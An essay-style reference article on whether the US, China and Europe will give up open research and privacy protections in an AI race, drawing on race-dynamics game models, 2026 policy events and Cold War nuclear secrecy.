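# Whether societies will give up open research and privacy safeguards to keep pace with rival nations in AI

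## What would be given up, and why do some say it must be?

The race argument in artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim that a country must drop some restraint because a rival without it would otherwise win. People apply it to many restraints, from safety testing to antitrust law. Two of the oldest are open research and privacy safeguards. Open research means publishing methods, results, code or models for anyone to read, check and build on. Privacy safeguards are legal limits on how companies and governments may collect, combine, search and reuse personal data. In most versions of the argument, the rival is China and the country that must choose is the United States, though European politicians also make a version of it.

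Some argue that publishing research gives a country's discoveries to its rival, and that data protection law deprives the country's own AI of training data. To address both concerns, a government would restrict what its laboratories release and relax the limits on the data they may use.

### The argument at its strongest

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against openness in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wanted to protect models' weights and what he called algorithmic secrets. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a spy who copies the file that holds them has the finished model. Algorithmic secrets are the technical ideas that make training cheaper or make new abilities possible.

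He thought the ideas were the more urgent problem. He estimated that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. That compounds to a factor of ten over two years and a hundred over four, and a rival without the methods would need that many times more computing power to keep up. He also estimated that American limits on chip sales raise the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold, so a single year of leaked methods would cancel out the effect of those limits.

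Aschenbrenner accepted that secrecy slows research. A company that loses a tenth of its speed to security rules is at a disadvantage against its competitors, but he argued that the country is better off with a lead that grows at 90 per cent of the old pace than with no lead. He proposed severe measures: data centres cut off from the internet, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, security clearances, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". He also tied the lead to safety, writing that a country one or two years ahead has time to pause and test a dangerous system, while a country one or two months ahead does not. This makes the argument hard to dismiss for people who care more about AI accidents than about national power. His whole case depends on Chinese researchers not finding the same methods independently.

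The case against privacy law is older, from a time when face and speech recognition were the field's best-known successes. The political scientist Graham Allison made it in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest in December 2019, drawing on work with an unnamed technology industry leader. Allison listed among America's handicaps a culture that puts privacy above security and laws that make large data sets hard to compile. The main example was face recognition, which San Francisco had banned, while the Chinese government had given four leading companies access to a database of more than 1.4 billion citizens' photographs.

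Allison's argument had a condition that people who repeat it often leave out. China would have the advantage if the following decade was mainly about applying known methods, because data would then decide the outcome. If the decade instead brought breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, the United States would have the advantage, since it can recruit from the whole world. Allison also wrote that the United States had "rightly chosen not to compete" in using AI to govern its people.

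Six months earlier, Schneier on Security's *AI Can Thrive in Open Societies* (2019) had disputed both halves of the argument. More data does not automatically make a better system. A face recogniser trained only on white men works badly on everyone else, even if it is trained on a great many of them. AlphaZero, a program from the British company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using any human games. The essay also predicted that open research would beat secret research because scientists gain from collaborating and exchanging ideas. The Go example is weaker evidence now, because chatbots learn from enormous quantities of human writing. But much of that writing is on the public web, which makes it a different kind of material from a government's files on its citizens.

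In Europe, the argument is about web data. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, complained in September 2025 that uncertainty over the legal use of public web data was delaying AI in Europe. According to research he cited, European firms pay about a fifth more for data than their American competitors because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law (Euronews, 2025). Eunews (2025) described the complaint more broadly, as one about a burden on Europeans that benefits both American and Chinese competitors. The rivals with looser rules therefore include a democracy, the United States.

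### The contest in late 2026

American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the leading frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time. They sell access to these models but keep the weights, or trained parameters, to themselves. The strongest Chinese model that outsiders can measure is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. For the best models of 2026, this is close to the reverse of the race argument's premise that an open country faces a closed one.

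The gap between the two countries is small. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched a given open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on a scale for comparing models over time, against 368 for the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures cover only released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

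The US government is trying to widen its lead over China, mostly by restricting chips. In November 2026 it issued rules against remote access to advanced American chips and servers, ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The rules cover exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). With these and other controls in force, Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, according to an estimate in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

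The other dispute is over distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. In July 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". A day later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. Fedasiuk (2026) recounts both episodes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. He supports sanctions for covert, industrial-scale copying but points out that every AI laboratory uses distillation. He argues that a ban would be unenforceable because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data. So a company that publishes nothing can still reveal part of what it knows through the product it sells. Fedasiuk expects a crackdown to slow Chinese progress without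 stopping it, since Chinese laboratories do serious research of their own.

None of this is settled. In October, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) forecast that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The frontier is also only one way to compare countries' progress in AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government policy have pushed Chinese developers towards other kinds of progress.

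### What the safeguards protect

Open research has several parts, and a country can close one while leaving the others open. A paper explains a method and gives the evidence for it. Code lets another group rerun the work and find mistakes. Weights let people use and adapt a model they could not afford to train, although weights alone do not show how the developer made it. Licences, running costs and access to training data also affect how open a model is in practice, which is why Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends work that treats openness as a gradient.

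Societies would also give up some of their exchange with foreign students and colleagues, who carry unwritten knowledge in both directions. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, regards America's ability to attract and keep foreign talent as its lasting advantage over China. On this view, restrictions may hurt China but risk hurting the United States more, because its research system depends on openness. Simon's publisher, the Quincy Institute, is a Washington think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy. The institute also argues, in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, that China now leads in much of science, so Americans who stop working with Chinese colleagues also stop seeing what those colleagues are doing. The number of joint papers between the two countries has fallen by some 20 per cent in recent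 years.

Privacy safeguards work differently for companies and for governments. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to use personal data, of which consent is the best known. A shop that takes a customer's address to deliver a parcel also may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. The United States has long relied on narrower laws for particular kinds of data, such as health records, and on the laws of individual states. The main American protection against the government is the warrant, which police get by persuading a judge that they have good reason to search. Courts, legislative committees and independent inspectors check afterwards what the agencies did.

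These rules matter most where someone wants to combine records. *How to Tackle the Data Collection Behind China's AI Ambitions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this happening in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government has detained Uighurs in large numbers. Officials there have used systems that draw on up to 60 data points, including communications and video surveillance, to decide whether a person needs "reeducation". Few of the records would condemn anyone alone, and a purpose limit is meant to stop them being combined. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, also makes a commercial case for privacy. It argues that protection raises consumers' trust and with it their demand for digital services, and that large American companies might gain most from looser European rules. If so, a European government that weakened its safeguards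 to become more competitive could help its foreign rivals.

### How states close research and loosen privacy

Classification is the most direct way to close research. The government marks information as secret, and only people with a clearance may see it. In the United States, classification generally applies only to information that the government produces, owns or controls, so it does not cover most of what a private AI company discovers unless the company works under a government contract.

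Export controls go further, requiring a government licence before a technology may reach foreign countries or people, even if it never crosses a border. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American controls. Under its *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in California who explains a controlled chip design to a visiting Chinese student has therefore exported it to China. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, and universities are among the typical licence holders. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* justifies the rule on the grounds that working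 in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information. Most university science falls under the fundamental research exclusion, which exempts research meant for open publication from most export controls.

A government can restrict research collaboration without a new law by attaching conditions to funding. Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that the Pentagon made federal funding for 30 universities depend on a review of their foreign partnerships, and that universities cut ties to comply. Support for research with China is also limited among American policymakers and foreign policy experts. In a 2026 survey of 1,249 of them, 28 per cent gave unconditional support to a collaboration with China and 68 per cent to the same sort of project with Germany, according to Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty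 Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*. The projects concerned batteries, biotechnology, robotics and environmental science, so the result applies to AI only by analogy.

Visa rules determine which foreign researchers can work in a country's laboratories. In July 2026 the Trump administration moved to tighten the terms for foreign students and journalists, citing visa fraud and national security, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*. Students could previously stay for their whole course. The new rule capped each stay at four years, after which they would have to apply for an extension, and a doctorate often takes longer than that. On 16 November a federal judge, Dennis Saylor, struck the policy down as arbitrary and unlawful, and the government has appealed, according to *特朗普拟限缩国际学生与记者签证期限 联邦法官裁定驳回* (2026) from 中国侨网,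 a news site for overseas Chinese. The same report places the rule within a wider campaign against immigration, so it should not be counted simply as a product of the AI race.

Governments can loosen privacy just as gradually. A legislature can add or widen a legal ground for using data. In Europe the argument is about legitimate interest, which allows an organization to use personal data without consent when its need outweighs the person's rights. If lawmakers declare that training AI counts as such an interest, consent will matter less, even though the rules on consent remain in force. Legislatures can also widen surveillance powers, such as Section 702 in the United States, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications, including their exchanges with Americans, without individual warrants. Agencies can also buy location histories gathered from phone apps from data brokers, and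 may thereby avoid the warrant they would need to demand similar records from a phone company.

### Four things to ask of a case

There are many ways to close research or weaken privacy and many reasons to do it, so a list of lost safeguards would prove little about national rivalry. Each case requires establishing whether anyone reduced a safeguard, whether rivalry was the stated reason, whether it was the real reason, and whether a court, a legislature or the government itself later reversed the change.

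Suppose that a country called Norland lets AI companies train on hospital records without asking the patients. The health minister tells parliament that a rival's companies already do this and that Norland cannot wait. Parliament passes the law and the companies receive the records, so privacy protection has actually been reduced, which a speech or a draft bill would not have done. The stated reason is rivalry, but it later emerges that the ministry drafted the same bill four years earlier to save money, before the rival had any such programme. Rivalry may have persuaded parliament to pass the bill, but the policy did not originate with it. Two years later a court annuls the law. The companies delete the records but keep the models they trained on them, so the privacy loss is only partly reversed.

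The reason that actually drives a change is usually the hardest to establish, because people who want the change for other reasons can justify it by citing the AI race. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* lists data privacy among the policy areas where this rhetoric has appeared. A company may keep its model weights closed to protect its revenue, or because it fears that someone will use them to build a weapon, and would do the same if China had no AI industry. The timing and design of a measure help to tell these motives apart. A rule probably has a cause other than the race if it was drafted before the rival was a threat, or if it binds everyone except the rival.

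## When does rivalry push countries to drop their safeguards?

Rivalry pushes a country to give up a safeguard only if doing so would speed up its AI development and it cares enough about finishing first to accept the loss. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, was an early attempt to work out how these conditions combine. Its model deals with precautions against AI accidents, so it needs some adjustment before it fits privacy or publishing.

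### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a level of caution s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Caution slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

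The number μ describes the technology. When it is large, differences in ability mostly determine who wins the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. When it is small, a careless team can overtake a much more capable one.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, so the team does not mind who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

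Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research at the time, since laboratories knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams are then in identical positions, and the solution is a level of caution that no team would want to change while the others keep to it (a Nash equilibrium). If all n teams choose the same level of caution, s, each wins with probability 1/n.

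Now let one team consider lowering its caution by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to the team on average, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), because the rival's AI may also fail. The difference is se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Against that, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n. Caution settles where the gain equals the cost, at se/μ = 1/n, which gives

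s = μ/(ne)

Where the formula gives more than 1, caution simply stays at 1. This is the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues report.

If two teams race with μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each chooses a caution level of s = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took every precaution. With five teams, caution falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, caution rises to 1 and the risk disappears. So two rivals with the same technology may drop half their caution or none of it, depending on how bad each thinks losing would be.

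### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take bigger risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on the best team's lead over the next, Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a level of caution more than Δ below the leader's level, s. Doing so has an expected value of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is how much less a team values a rival's safe success than its own. To leave the second team no reason to try, the leader must lower its own caution to Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader takes only a tenth of full caution, and nine in ten such races end in disaster.

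The table shows the overall risk of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row but is rarely possible. Which of the other two columns is safer depends on the circumstances. At e = 0.5, the race is safer when everyone knows everything than when each team knows only about itself. If μ rises to 2, with two teams and e = 1, private knowledge is safer, with a risk of 33 per cent compared with 42 per cent for public knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know where enmity and μ are low, and to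 keep it secret where they are higher.

This gives open research only conditional support. A rival learns how close it is from a published test score and can get closer by using a published method. Both kinds of publication look dangerous if the leader's caution is Δ/e, because a smaller lead means less caution, but lower enmity means more. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, and note that secrecy can hinder trust. If a shared discovery halved both the lead and the enmity, the leader's caution would not change.

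### From accident precautions to privacy and openness

To apply the model to privacy, we can let s stand for how much of its data protection a country keeps. The model fits poorly in one important way, because it assumes that a team that cuts corners and loses harms nobody, since only the winner finishes an AI. If a country opens its patients' records to AI companies, those patients lose their privacy even if the country comes second.

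Suppose the model leaves out the risk of disaster, and giving up all protection instead lowers a country's payoff by k, whether it wins or loses. Cutting protection by ε still raises the chance of winning by ε/μ. If e is the difference in payoff between winning and losing, that is worth eε/μ, while the cut lowers the payoff by kε. So a country whose rivals keep full protection will keep it too if k is greater than e/μ. The condition no longer depends on the number of rivals. With μ = 1, the country only has to value its privacy more than the difference between winning and losing.

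Much then depends on who sets k. A minister who would take the blame for losing the race and has little to fear from a search of the records may set k low.

Open research fits the model even less well. In the model, caution slows only the team that exercises it. Publishing takes a laboratory little time, and its main competitive drawback is that a rival can read the paper and speed up. The laboratory also benefits from outsiders' corrections and improvements. Openness therefore changes both sides' capabilities, and only evidence can show whether it widens or narrows the gap between them.

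Another assumption in the model is that each unit of caution reduces speed by one unit. If privacy law does not slow AI, a country gains nothing by dropping it, however intense the rivalry. In the model, only the first team to finish wins a prize, even if another finishes a few months later. The teams also choose separately and cannot enforce a promise to keep s at 1, although Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of a dangerous race.

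### How long a lead lasts

According to the evidence in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), the weakest of these assumptions is that the race has a single finish line. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls dropping safety rules in order to win "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that it makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more to a country's security than dropping the rules takes away.

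Abiri has good figures for his first point. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrower gap to falling costs, openly released models, researchers who change jobs, and the efficient methods that Chinese engineers developed when they could not buy the best chips.

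He also cites MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. This probably overstates the convergence, because the leading models were by then scoring near the maximum and had little room to differ. The Chatbot Arena result is more reliable, and the gap of about three months between the best American and Chinese models in December 2026 also suggests convergence. If first place is valuable for only three months, e should be low. Aschenbrenner would reply that three months could be decisive once AI systems begin to improve themselves.

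Abiri's evidence supports privacy safeguards more than it supports open research. By his figures, developers openly released 65.7 per cent of 2023's foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), and he counts this openness among the reasons no lead lasts. When advances spread quickly, the case for giving up privacy is weaker, because the advantage is brief and people cannot easily get back the privacy they have lost. But someone who believes in racing can take the same openness as a reason to stop publishing, if secrecy would slow the spread.

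Abiri's evidence that rules cost developers little speed is weaker and comes mostly from other industries. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a "sandbox" in which firms try out new products under supervision. Authorisation took 40 per cent less time for these firms, and those that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the firms that completed them were probably stronger from the start. Abiri also gives a counterexample. He says the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

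Abiri reports that China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require security assessments before some public releases, and that Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited about six months for its assessment. The government had also dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, which Abiri presents as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice. So China, the rival in the race argument, has its own restraints and faces some of the same pressure to loosen them. However, these rules protect the Communist Party's control over what people read more than they protect privacy.

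### If both sides would rather hold back

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the opposite assumption to Abiri's, that the prize is enormous. They grant that the first state to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage. That prospect would give a rival strong reasons to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overpower their own country's courts and legislature. A project in a race would have to work quickly and in secret, without public input, so the country would give up openness long before it knew whether it had won.

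They conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other will, and races only out of fear that the other is racing. Their illustration gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (By the usual convention their printed table has those last two figures the wrong way round, but only this reading fits their description.)

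We can use these numbers to work out how much trust the two sides need. Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better when p is greater than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspection could work even if it is far from perfect.

The result depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, each side would need better than even odds that the other would hold back. If a lone racer could expect 12, racing would be the better choice however much each side trusted the other. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe such a situation, in which American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. A government that puts its survival first will then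 build it.

Privacy does not have stakes of this kind, because nobody expects a war to break out when a government searches its own citizens' records. A government might therefore be content to be the only one that has dropped its privacy safeguards. It would hold back only if it, or the people it answers to, valued privacy at home. The trust dilemma better describes secrecy around the most powerful AI systems, where each side's secrecy frightens the other.

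In such a dilemma, a false belief that a rival is racing can lead it to start. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, at least in public, but may feel compelled to start if Americans act as though it were. They also point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either. The newer American restrictions on remote access to chips count against that reading. Public behaviour is also weak evidence about a secret project, and a cautious government will want stronger evidence.

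### Why a rival's restraint is hard to check

Most arms races are wasteful for both sides, yet treaties to stop them are uncommon. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Katzke and Futerman summarise. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but the same monitoring may expose secrets that make a country easier to attack. An inspector checking that an army does not have one kind of weapon also sees which kinds it does have. If inspections thorough enough to be convincing are also dangerous, a government may prefer to pay for the arms race.

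Katzke and Futerman also draw on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about technologies with both civilian and military uses, which argues that agreements are easiest when inspectors can tell the two uses apart and the technology is not closely integrated into the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, and Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for it is unlikely to succeed. They think superintelligence is different because building it would take enormous data centres that satellites can see. But they acknowledge that this could change if developers learn to train it across many sites or with much less computing power.

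A promise to respect privacy would be among the hardest to check. Searching personal records requires no special building, and a tax office and a security service can use the same database. To confirm that China was not using its citizens' data in a forbidden way, American inspectors would need access to its security agencies' systems. China would want the same access in return, and neither government is likely to agree.

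Openness is easier to observe, but only in part. Outsiders can count the papers and models a country releases but not what it withholds, so a rival could publish a great deal and still keep its most important result secret.

Rivals can still share some information without verifying everything. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons had them too. Rendall and colleagues argue that methods for keeping AI under control belong in the same category, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its systems. Sharing these methods would keep part of AI research open even between countries that distrust each other, and would require no inspectors. However, separating them from methods that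 simply make a model more capable would take some care.

### What the talks of 2026 did and did not agree

The American and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, discussed AI repeatedly in 2026, and their talks can help show whether enmity and mistrust between the two countries can change. At a summit in Beijing in May, both governments claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their official accounts and found that the two governments meant different things by the term.

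At a three-day summit in Washington in September, the United States and China made more specific commitments. They agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind.) It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*).

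The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, is vaguer and does not mention military decisions (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). In it, Xi says that the two countries should guard against security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, and Trump calls for more cooperation on "super intelligence".

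Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described the presidents holding hands and briefly hugging while the disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new American restrictions among the threats to the improved relationship.

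The channel for incidents is modest evidence that mistrust can fall, because two governments that saw no common interest in AI would not have set one up. But even bitter enemies want to avoid accidents, and the Cold War "red telephone", the comparison Berkowitz mentions, coexisted with decades of hostility. The talks did little to change what either side stands to gain by racing. Neither Berkowitz's report of the September agreement nor Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions a limit on what a country may build, a right to inspect it, published research or personal data. Even the promise Bessent described would be very hard to check, because a foreign government cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

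## Did Cold War rivalry end open research in the United States?

Most American university science stayed open during the Cold War and was published in journals anyone could read. This suggests that rivalry with a closed country does not always force an open one to close its research. The United States competed in technology for more than four decades with the Soviet Union, which kept far more of its science secret and spied on American laboratories. The United States did close its research on nuclear weapons. Officials also tried to restrict academic cryptography, the science of codes, but largely failed.

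### The garrison state that never arrived

The political scientist Harold Lasswell described the fear before the Cold War began, in *The Garrison State* (Lasswell, 1941). He considered a future in which soldiers, whom he called "specialists on violence", would be the most powerful group in society. Aerial bombing had put civilians in as much danger as troops, so a government preparing for war would have to organise everybody for it. Its rulers would abolish legislatures, replace elections with plebiscites and end "the free communication of fact and interpretation". No organised economic, religious or cultural life would survive outside the government. Lasswell called this outcome probable but not inevitable.

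Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, argued in his book *In the shadow of the garrison state* (2000) that the United States did not become a garrison state mainly because Americans were suspicious of state power. Many voters and politicians disliked heavy taxes, conscription and central planning on principle. The constitution divided power between the president, Congress and the courts, which gave opponents of any measure several chances to stop it. Businesses and other organised groups had their own interests to defend. Congress never passed the universal military training that President Truman wanted, for example, and the armed forces came to buy most of their weapons from private companies instead of making them in government arsenals.

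Other scholars have been less sure that American attitudes explain so much. Cox (2001), reviewing Friedberg's book in the Journal of American History, remarked drily that the United States had proved the exception to the rule "as in all things". Geography is a competing explanation, and even Domin (2002), who found Friedberg convincing, mentions the country's favourable location and comparative lack of military threats. Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron* (1998) traces the origins of a "national security state" in the decade after 1945. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Cold War, But No Garrison State* (2001) considers it alongside Friedberg's book. Hogan's and Friedberg's accounts are compatible, because a country can avoid military rule and still acquire permanent agencies with wide powers over what scientists may say.

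The treatment of scientists in the 1950s gives some support to both. *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how immigration laws of 1950 and 1952 kept many distinguished European scientists away from American meetings and university posts. Congress also pressed research funding agencies to demand loyalty oaths, even for unclassified work. But the board of the National Science Foundation refused, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences advised against special loyalty tests, and the Eisenhower administration accepted that advice in 1956. In 1954 the administration had set up an Office of Strategic Information, without legislation, because it feared that the Soviet Union was collecting American industrial and military information. The office closed in 1957. The Defense Department thought it redundant, and Congress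 worried about its effect on science. This is close to what Friedberg's explanation would predict.

Patent secrecy fits his explanation badly. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency thinks that disclosing it would harm national security. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the number of secrecy orders in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, and stayed above 4,000 for the next twenty years. An emergency that Truman had proclaimed during the Korean War kept old orders alive without review until 1979. No court had ever examined whether an order was justified. The orders affected only a small share of inventions. In the 1979 fiscal year, there were 243 new orders and more than 100,000 patent applications.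 The orders may have lasted because they affected so few inventors, who were scattered and forbidden by law to describe what they had lost.

### How nuclear physics closed

Scientists made the first attempt to close nuclear research, and the rival they feared was Nazi Germany. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to Britain, realised in the 1930s that if one nuclear reaction could set off two more, the process might release enormous energy. When he learned in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he urged colleagues in New York to keep further work secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, replied "Nuts!" According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought they should assume the danger was real.

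German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia that March, and Szilard's group sent a proposal to Paris. Physicists would submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted it could work but went along with it.

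Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French team, refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep such an agreement. Fermi had written in February that he was working on the same problem, without mentioning secrecy. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. So friendly laboratories with a common enemy had already faced the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe between hostile states.

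American physicists imposed secrecy on themselves the following year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what scientific journals published, and editors began sending it papers on uranium whenever they were in doubt. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, released in 1945, calls the system "purely voluntary" and very successful. By the time it began, published research had already shown that uranium fission releases neutrons, the particles that could sustain a chain reaction, and had identified the form of uranium that splits most readily. But physicists withheld several later results, including the discovery that carbon could help to sustain a reaction. German researchers had given up on carbon after a mistaken measurement, which a published American figure might have corrected. This is good evidence that secrecy can hinder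 a rival, at least when the researchers are few and willing.

Congress made the secrecy permanent after the war. Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, recounts the process in a study printed with the House committee's report. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that favoured free publication of basic science and allowed a new Atomic Energy Commission to restrict technical details. Fermi and other prominent physicists opposed continued controls on basic research, warning that the United States would lose its scientific superiority without free research. Then, in January and February 1946, the public learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. McMahon's committee rewrote the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section and renamed it "Control of Information".

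The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Unlike ordinary classified information, this data was secret from the start, and it stayed secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. The commission applied this rule, later known as "born classified", even to an idea that a private citizen had at home. Many members of the House wanted harsher controls, including the death penalty for some disclosures, and the bill survived one motion to send it back to committee by nine votes.

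The same law gave the government a monopoly on the materials. Anyone who wanted to work with them needed the commission's permission and worked under contracts and agreements with secrecy rules. Hewlett argues that, through the 1950s, this let the commission avoid the awkward question of whether it could censor a private person. Secrecy was never complete. In 1948 the commission lifted it from mathematics, instruments and much of physics and biology, but kept barring open work on fission, weapons and the properties of uranium and plutonium. Companies that wanted to build power reactors pressed for access, and a new law in 1954 let them see restricted information if they accepted the commission's security rules.

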